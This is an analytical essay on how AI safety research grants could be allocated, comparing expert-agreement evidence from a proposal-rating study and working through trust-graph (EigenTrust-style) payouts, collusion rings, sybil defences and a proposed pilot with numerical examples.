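The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, or AISTOF, has one full-time employee. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. It has raised $30 million in three years, and based on that, the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it gives about $10 million a year.

According to a commenter on *Alignment Fellowship*, the donor picks one energetic, trusted person, agrees with them on what sort of grantee to look for, and then mostly doesn't interfere. The donor uses regular spending reports to help decide how much more to give. The commenter thought AISTOF was the best funder in the field, saying it had excellent taste and treated grantees much better than other funders did.

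The same commenter had once paid about $12,000 for a mathematician to spend a year learning about alignment. The mathematician later discovered "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that make language models misbehave. This is another success picked out in hindsight, but it shows how cheaply a well-connected person can give a newcomer a start.

One person can act fast and has no colleagues to trade favours with, but an applicant who fails to impress that person has nobody else at the fund to turn to. A donor who cannot judge research can learn from the reports where the money went, but not whether someone else would have chosen better.

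### The same people in several places

All these methods favour researchers who know the people with budgets, and some of those people have several roles. Three of the six recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) served again in 2025. In 2026, a new programme for small, fast grants recruited three Manifund regrantors as its first reviewers, according to *Find funding fast*. One was Ryan Kidd, whose main job, according to Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, is chief executive of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that received $289,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. Many of Manifund's 2025 regrantors had earlier received grants from Manifund.

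Such ties mean that an applicant rejected by one funder may meet the same judges at another. They do not prove favouritism, since a funder looking for experts in a small field will find people who have received grants. Six of the 20 projects that received the most money from Manifund's 2025 regrantors also appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list. The other 14 do not, which suggests that regranting reaches some different projects.

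The donor behind the fellowship plan faced this problem when commenters suggested asking well-known researchers to choose. One commenter warned that such people were probably "already steering most of the effort and funding in the field". Braun complains more generally that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious research. Manifund replies that it has also given budgets to promising people with fewer connections. Becker received one of these budgets in 2023 and later joined METR, which tests what AI models can do.

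Adding more independent funders creates a different risk, known as the unilateralist's curse. If any one of them can fund a project, a harmful proposal can get funded because just one funder misjudges it. If ten funders each have a 10 per cent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one funds the project is 65 per cent. Funders can reduce this risk by sharing warnings, but a widely shared warning can also shut out a good project that an influential person has misunderstood.

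The 2025 map of co-authorship showed that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly co-author papers with others in their own field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track brings in recommenders interested in subjects closer to AI ethics, such as discrimination and monopoly power. These recommenders made up a quarter of all recommenders in 2025 but directed only 5 per cent of the money. They may have seen fewer good uses for it, or Tallinn may have given their judgement less weight.

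Other recommenders also supported such work, and applications aimed only at fairness received $3.6 million in all. Still, the Fairness Track itself directed only a small sum. Adding seeds from other fields to make a trust graph less insular will likewise change little if the calculation gives those seeds little weight.

### Secret nominators and prediction markets

A commenter on *Alignment Fellowship* suggested asking about ten wise people with different views, none of them candidates, to nominate researchers. Each would name one person for every available place and briefly explain why. The nominators would not know who the others were. The donor would screen the nominations, invite two or three full applications or interviews per place, and make the final choice.

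With three places, this would produce at most 30 nominations and nine interviews. Few people would waste time applying, and candidates would not know whom to lobby. Secrecy would also make agreement among the nominators more meaningful, because they could not follow one another. The donor liked that feature but said he had nothing better than a "vibe-check" for making the final choice. A researcher unknown to all ten nominators would get no help from the plan and would never learn that they had been passed over.

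Another commenter wanted to use prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Traders would predict which proposals a respected but busy alignment researcher, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky or John Wentworth, would find most promising. The donor would fund the proposals with the best forecasts unless the researcher vetoed them.

The researcher would have to judge some proposals to settle the bets. With 800 proposals, she might read 40 chosen at random, and the organisers could cancel the bets on the rest. Traders would not know which 40 she would read, so they would have a reason to forecast all 800 carefully. Campaigning for votes would achieve little, particularly if the researcher readily disagreed with others.

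The main objection is that traders would earn money by copying the researcher's mistakes. If she wrongly dismissed a whole approach, they would predict low ratings for every proposal that used it. Her veto could stop bad projects with high predicted ratings, but it would not rescue good ones she would have rejected herself. A funder could run separate markets for several researchers who disagree, which would be like choosing a trust graph's seeds from different camps.

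### How far experts agree

These methods all assume that experienced researchers can recognise good work. TASTE, a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, provides some of the best evidence on this. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote all the proposals.

Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Random choice would produce 50 per cent agreement.

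| Preferences counted | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which rose clearly above chance only among the 65 of 353 preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after talking to a colleague. To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with estimated agreement of 77 per cent.

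For many of these pairs, no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. This probably makes agreement look slightly lower than it is. For 50 pairs, an outside researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement on those pairs was 83 per cent.

An ordinary endorsement is closer to the 53 per cent result than to the 77 per cent one, because endorsers seldom discuss their opinion with someone who disagrees, and most forms do not ask how sure they are. A funder could ask for both a discussion and a confidence rating but, unlike the test, could not discard the uncertain cases. Those cases matter most in a grant round because they include many applicants near the cut-off.

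Researchers may agree more about real applicants than about these proposals. One model wrote every proposal, and the program that produced them had already removed weaker ones, so they may have differed little in quality. An endorser may also have watched the applicant work for years. But when applicants to the Volkswagen Foundation reviewed one another's real proposals, differences between reviewers again explained more of the variation in scores than differences between proposals did.

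Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17 per cent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A short conversation can correct such errors. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work on new models, and 21 per cent from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. A trust graph cannot settle those disagreements, but personalised scores could show a funder which camp supports whom.

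### Why agreement is not accuracy

If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53 per cent would then mean that each is right about 62 per cent of the time, and agreement of 77 per cent would mean about 87 per cent. Even 62 per cent accuracy would make endorsements useful in large numbers, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

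But researchers' mistakes may not be independent. Suppose they all share a false belief that leads them to choose the worse proposal in 40 of 100 pairs, and they judge the rest correctly. They would always agree but be right only 60 per cent of the time, and adding more researchers with the same belief would not help. The ten researchers in the TASTE study came from two places, MATS and the research centre Constellation, so they may well share some assumptions. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so their preferences could not be checked against results.

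The same limit applies to replacing human judges with AI models. Fable 5 scored 60 per cent on TASTE, the best of any model, and the others did no better than chance. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so later models may well close the gap. A model that matched these researchers' judgements perfectly could read every application in a round, but it would repeat any mistakes they shared.

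## An alignment grant round worked through with numbers

No alignment funder appears to have paid out grants by trust score, but Optimism has done so for software. In 2025 it budgeted 8 million OP for tools that help programmers build on its networks, according to Cervone, a co-founder of the data group Open Source Observer. It divided the money using EigenTrust, and Open Source Observer's *S7* explains the method. The seeds were applications, tools and developers, weighted by figures such as transaction counts, fees and the number of people who had starred a tool's code. Trust passed from applications to the tools they depended on, directly and through the applications' developers. A tool could receive money only if at least three active applications depended on it or ten developers had engaged with it. The program ignored links between a team's own projects.

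Voters chose the settings instead of the winners. Carl Cervone's forum post *Retro Funding S7* offered them three versions, which favoured widely used tools, fast-growing tools or tools with active developer communities. One voter objected that stars were easy to manipulate and that voters had "extremely little control". They also could not tell whom each version would pay, because projects were still signing up. Keeping the winners unknown makes it harder to vote for friends, but it also makes people choose settings without seeing their effects.

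An invented round can show what the settings do. Suppose a funder divides $1 million among researchers in proportion to their trust, so someone with 1 per cent of all trust gets $10,000. Everyone endorses somebody, and the restart probability, a, is 0.15 unless stated otherwise.

### Two equally good camps

Half the researchers work on AI control and half on theory, and the two camps do equally good work. Each camp gives a share x of its endorsements to the other. A share s of the seeds, by weight, belongs to theory. If T is theory's share of all trust, then

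T = (1 − a)[(1 − x)T + x(1 − T)] + as

Inside the brackets are the trust that theorists pass to one another and the trust that reaches them from control. The last term is what theory's seeds receive from restarts. Solving for T gives

T = [(1 − a)x + as] / [a + 2x(1 − a)]

| Where the seeds are | Endorsements that cross between camps | Theory's share | Theory's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in control | 5% | 18% | $181,000 |
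| Evenly split | 5% | 50% | $500,000 |
| All in control | 20% | 35% | $347,000 |

When all the seeds are in control, theory loses almost two-thirds of what it deserves, even though nobody has cheated. Quadrupling the endorsements between camps recovers about half of the loss, but a funder can't make people value work they haven't read. Moving seeds is easier, and each tenth of the seed weight moved from control to theory brings theory another $64,000.

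Moving seeds has such a regular effect because the overall scores are a weighted average of the personalised scores, with the seeds as the weights, as *Fairness-Aware PageRank* (Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues, 2020) shows. This average can hide large differences between starting points. In one of the paper's examples, a network of 92 books about American politics, left-wing books made up 47 per cent of the titles and received 46 per cent of the total score, which looks fair. But when the calculation started from a single left-wing book, left-wing books usually received more than 80 per cent of the score that links passed on. When it started from a right-wing book, they usually received less than 20 per cent.

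A funder could therefore publish the results from several viewpoints side by side. In the invented round, theory would get $181,000 from control's viewpoint and $819,000 from its own. Staff could see from a gap that wide that the result depends mostly on their choice of seeds. An applicant who scored well from both viewpoints would have much stronger support than the average alone could show.

Splitting the seeds evenly gives an even result only if the camps are equally willing to endorse each other. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues also examined a network of political blogs in which left-wing blogs made up 48 per cent of the total but received 33 per cent of the score. Left-wing blogs linked to right-wing ones at 28 per cent of the rate expected by chance, while right-wing blogs linked to left-wing ones at 4 per cent.

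Suppose that theorists give 20 per cent of their endorsements to control but receive 5 per cent of control's. With evenly split seeds, theory's share falls from 50 to 32 per cent. To bring it back to half, the funder would have to put about 93 per cent of the seed weight in theory. The example assumes that the two camps' work is equally good, so the calculation penalises theorists for reading widely. But the same endorsements would appear if control's work were better and both camps knew it, and a real funder would have to find out which explanation is right.

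Researchers have proposed changing the endorsements themselves. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues prove that every viewpoint can be fair, by their definition, only if each person's trust goes to the groups in fixed proportions. Wang, Zhou and Gionis (2025), in *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting*, look for smaller changes to the weights of existing links that bring each group's total close to a target. Both methods need someone to decide in advance how much each group should get. They also alter what people said, so a researcher who endorsed only control work might see part of her trust go to theorists she considers mistaken.

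Wang and colleagues prefer this to changing the seeds or the restart probability, because they regard both as outside the designer's control in real applications. In a grant round, changing the seeds is the better option, because the funder already has to choose them and can explain that choice more easily than a decision to rewrite people's endorsements.

### A closed ring

Now suppose that Boris gives a share w of his endorsements to a group whose members endorse only one another. They may be fake accounts or real friends. In each round the ring keeps whatever did not go back to the seeds and gets a little more from Boris. If T is now the ring's total score and t_B is Boris's score, then

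T = (1 − a)T + (1 − a)w t_B

which gives

T = (1 − a)w t_B / a

If the ring gets 10 per cent of Boris's endorsements, its total score is 57 per cent of his. If his score is worth $20,000, the ring collects about $11,300. Its members would have received just $1,700 if they had endorsed only outsiders who never endorsed them back. Endorsing only one another therefore multiplies their funding by 1/a, or almost seven. At a = 0.5, the ring's total is only 10 per cent of Boris's score, and endorsing only one another doubles its funding.

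The number of accounts does not appear in the formula, so a thousand fakes share the same $11,300 as two. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, report that a single partner is often enough to multiply someone's PageRank score by three or four. The protection against large numbers of fakes depends on the payout rule. If the funder guaranteed at least $1,000 to everyone with a score above zero, 100 fakes would collect at least $100,000.

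Hopcroft and Sheldon propose hitting time, the method in the MeritRank comparison that ignores repeat visits. Under it, a person who changes only whom they endorse cannot overtake anyone who started with at least twice their score. In a ring of two, the person Boris endorses would count once and the partner 0.85 times, for a total of 1.85 instead of 6.67. But each extra fake in a chain would add to the total, and a very long chain would bring it back to about 6.67. The method therefore works best for a funder who has checked that everyone is real. The scores also no longer add up to one, so the funder would have to rescale them before dividing the money.

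### What a higher restart probability does to theory

Raising a to defend against rings also affects honest researchers far from the seeds. The figures below still assume 5 per cent cross-endorsement and a ring that receives 10 per cent of Boris's endorsements.

| Restart probability | Ring's total compared with Boris's score | Theory's share, all seeds in control | Theory's share, seeds evenly split |
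|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 190% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 57% | 18% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 23% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 4.5% | 50% |

With all the seeds in control, raising a from 0.15 to 0.5 takes about $9,300 from the ring, if Boris's score stays at $20,000, and about $135,000 from theory. The change would have to take that much from about 15 such rings to match what theory loses. The sums are not quite comparable, because the money theory loses goes to good researchers in control, while money that goes to the ring is wasted. Still, a funder who raised a after one scandal could easily make the round less fair.

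The defence hurts theory because trust reaches both theory and the ring through a small number of endorsements. Viswanath, Post and colleagues demonstrated the problem by experiment in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (2010). They built a network of 512 honest people and attached 256 fakes to it with 40 links. Then they rearranged the honest people's links, a few at a time, until only five links joined two halves of 256, an eighth as many as joined the fakes to the honest people. Methods such as SybilGuard detected the fakes well at first but were close to guessing by the end. Across eight real networks, the methods tended to be less accurate where the divisions were stronger (a correlation of −0.81).

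Raising a also gives the seeds more money. At a = 0.5, each of ten equally weighted seeds would get at least $50,000 just for being a seed. In measuring personalised fairness, Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues subtract the score that comes directly from restarts, and a funder should do the same before paying anyone. With that correction, theory's share would still fall sharply, from 21 per cent at a = 0.15 to 9 per cent at a = 0.5, but by less than without it.

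The funder can avoid this problem by splitting the seeds evenly, as the last column of the table shows. If the camps also endorse each other equally, theory gets half the money at every value of a, so the funder can raise a to weaken rings without reducing theory's share. If theory endorses control more than control endorses theory, raising a to 0.5 increases theory's share from 32 to 44 per cent.

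But this protects only the camps that the funder knows about. Suppose there is a third camp of the same size and quality, and each camp gives 2.5 per cent of its endorsements to each of the others. If all the seeds come from control and theory, the third camp gets 10 per cent of the money at a = 0.15 and 2.3 per cent at a = 0.5, although it deserves one-third.

When the seeds are varied and a is high, the allocation also starts to resemble a quota. Wang and colleagues note that a group's share can't fall below a times its share of the seeds. With half the seeds and a at 0.5, theory would get at least $250,000 even if no control researcher endorsed any theorist. Like SOFA's base sum, this guarantee protects weak camps as well as unfashionable ones. At a = 1, the endorsements would have no effect, and the funder would in effect be dividing the money directly.

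### Twenty newcomers

None of these settings helps someone nobody has endorsed. Suppose the funder copies EigenTrust and sets aside a tenth of the budget, $100,000, for people with a score of zero. Every other award shrinks by a tenth, so theory's $181,000 becomes $163,000.

If 20 real newcomers and 180 fakes share the reserve equally, each gets $500. The real newcomers receive $10,000 in total and the attacker $90,000. Checking identities would return that $90,000 to the real newcomers, giving them $5,000 each. At 15 minutes a person, checking all 200 would take 50 hours, so each hour would save $1,800, a better return than most other safeguards in the round.

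Five thousand dollars still doesn't pay for much work. The funder could instead award four $25,000 grants by lottery. With identity checks, each real newcomer would have a one-in-five chance of a grant, compared with one in 50 without them.

Reading the proposals would be better still, and 20 are few enough for someone to read them all. Suppose that four of the 20 newcomers are excellent, and that a reader approves 60 per cent of their proposals and 10 per cent of the others. On average, the reader approves four people, of whom 2.4 are excellent. A lottery that chose four people would pick an average of 0.8 excellent ones.

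### Adjusting the endorsements

Excluding endorsements between close colleagues would help against rings and raise the share of endorsements that cross between camps. Suppose that out of every 100 endorsements, five go to the other camp and 45 go to colleagues within the endorser's own camp. If the funder removes those 45, that share rises from 5 to 9 per cent. With all the seeds in the control camp, theory's share then rises from 18 to 25 per cent. As under SOFA, people like Clara, whose only supporter supervised her, would lose out.

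A milder rule discounts repeated endorsements from the same laboratory. If each counts half as much as the one before, five are worth about 1.9, while three endorsements from separate laboratories are worth 3. This would reduce the influence of a group of friends, but also of a specialist team whose members are the only people able to judge one another's work.

Old endorsements could lose weight in a similar way. Optimism's version used a half-life, the time an endorsement takes to lose half its weight. With a half-life of one year, a two-year-old endorsement has a quarter of the weight of a new one. If Boris endorsed Clara two years ago and Dev today, Clara gets 20 per cent of his trust and Dev gets 80 per cent.

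But EigenTrust's normalisation can cancel the effect. If Boris has endorsed nobody since Clara, the program scales her weight back up to 100 per cent, however old the endorsement is. So someone who left the field years ago would still pass on all their trust. Discounts for shared laboratories have the same flaw when all of a person's endorsements are discounted equally. The funder can fix both by sending the lost weight to the seeds before the program normalises the rest.

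Caps on awards depend on identity checks too. If each account in a ring of two would get $30,000, a cap of $20,000 per account cuts the ring's total from $60,000 to $40,000. Adding a third account would let the ring collect the full $60,000 again.

Human reviewers can catch problems that no formula can detect, but they may undervalue less visible work. Cervone describes two submissions that Open Source Observer made to an earlier Optimism round. Its reports and analysis received 88,000 OP, the highest award in the round, while its data infrastructure received 36,000 OP, though it had taken much more work. He concluded that visible work tends to win more than work with deeper, longer-term effects. He had an interest in the outcome, but the same tendency could leave an alignment researcher who maintains a useful data set underfunded while others are rewarded for popular essays.

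| Design choice | Failure it reduces | What it may worsen | Case that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied seeds | Insularity | One badly chosen seed can promote a whole ring | SybilRank's seeds in several communities |
| Several viewpoints side by side | Insularity hidden by an average | Staff must choose between rankings, and may favour people they know | The network of political books |
| Identity checks | Sybil attacks | Pseudonymous researchers may stay away | Gitcoin's fake donors |
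| Caps on what one person can receive or pass on | Entrenchment, and damage from careless endorsers | Attackers gain more from extra accounts, and large projects may get too little | Advogato's capacities |
| Discounts for correlated endorsers | Collusion | Small specialist groups lose influence | Gitcoin's cluster matching |
| Conflict exclusions | Collusion | Newcomers may lose the only person who knows their work | The rules proposed for SOFA |
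| Expiry of endorsements | Entrenchment | Organised groups can renew endorsements fastest | Advogato's outdated certificates, though MeritRank's tests point the other way |
| Newcomer reserve | Entrenchment | Fake newcomers can take most of the money | EigenTrust's 10 per cent reserve |
| Human review | Collusion that detectors miss or wrongly suspect | Well-known and visible work gains an advantage | Clarivate's journal cases |

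Of these measures, a funder should adopt identity checks first, because caps and the newcomer reserve can do more harm than good without them. It should also choose varied seeds before increasing a. Expiry has the weakest support and can wait, particularly in a young field where few endorsements are old.

### A pilot

*Improving metrics and evaluation algos for Retro Funding*, a forum post about Optimism's programme, announced the first payments and said that stress-testing of the algorithms would begin the next day. It sensibly invited outsiders to help, but the money had already been paid. An alignment funder could test its algorithms before paying anyone by scoring people who applied to an earlier round.

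Applicants from about three years ago would suit the test, since some of their work should now be available. The main danger is hindsight, because researchers asked today whom they would have endorsed in 2023 will know who has since succeeded. The program should therefore use only evidence from before the original decisions, such as forum upvotes, citations and old references. This evidence is worse than proper endorsements, so the funder should also collect new endorsements in a current round, calculate the scores and keep them hidden until it has made its grants in the usual way.

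Experts would then compare pairs of the old proposals without seeing names, trust scores or the original decisions. The sample should include proposals from people with low scores, because otherwise the pilot could not show whom the graph had missed. *Deep Funding* (Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta) describes a scheme based on a similar idea, in which bots, models and traders predict how a jury would value pieces of software.

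The sample also has to be large enough to tell the graph's results from luck. With 100 independent pairs, random guesses would agree with the experts between 40 and 60 per cent of the time in 19 tests out of 20. With 400 pairs, the range would narrow to 45 to 55 per cent. Since experts often disagree, a useful graph might agree with them only 60 per cent of the time, which would be barely distinguishable from luck with 100 pairs. The funder should also test a plain count of endorsements. If the count did as well as the graph, the rest of the calculation would be unnecessary.

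Later results are a useful separate check because experts may share the same mistaken assumptions. Open Source Observer tried a similar check for Optimism by comparing the number of active developers on funded projects in the six months before and after a round, with projects that had never received the funding as a baseline. But the baseline projects may have been weaker from the start, and six months would be far too short for most alignment research.

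An alignment funder should instead check whether people with higher trust scores went on to do better work, looking separately at past winners and rejected applicants. Mixing the groups would credit the graph with what the grants had achieved. Experts should again judge the later work without seeing names, since citation counts would favour people who were already well known.

Before any money depends on the scores, the funder should also plant rings and fake accounts in a copy of the graph and measure what they would collect. It should publish the conditions for abandoning or redesigning the graph before it sees any results. For example, it could stop if any of the following happened:

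1. The graph agreed with the blind reviewers no more often than a plain count of endorsements did.
2. A camp that the reviewers rated as equally good got less than half the money its size would suggest.
3. A planted ring that received a tenth of one person's endorsements ended up with more than a fifth of that person's score.
4. Collecting and checking endorsements took more hours than the scores saved in reading.

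Even these loose limits are hard to meet in the invented round. If all the seeds are in the control camp, theory passes the second test only when a is below about 0.09, and the ring stays within the limit of the third test only when a is above about 0.33, so no value of a passes both. If the seeds are split evenly, any value of a above 0.33 passes both, but the overlooked third camp would still get far too little. The pilot would reveal this shortfall only if people from that camp had applied in the past and the reviewers read their proposals.
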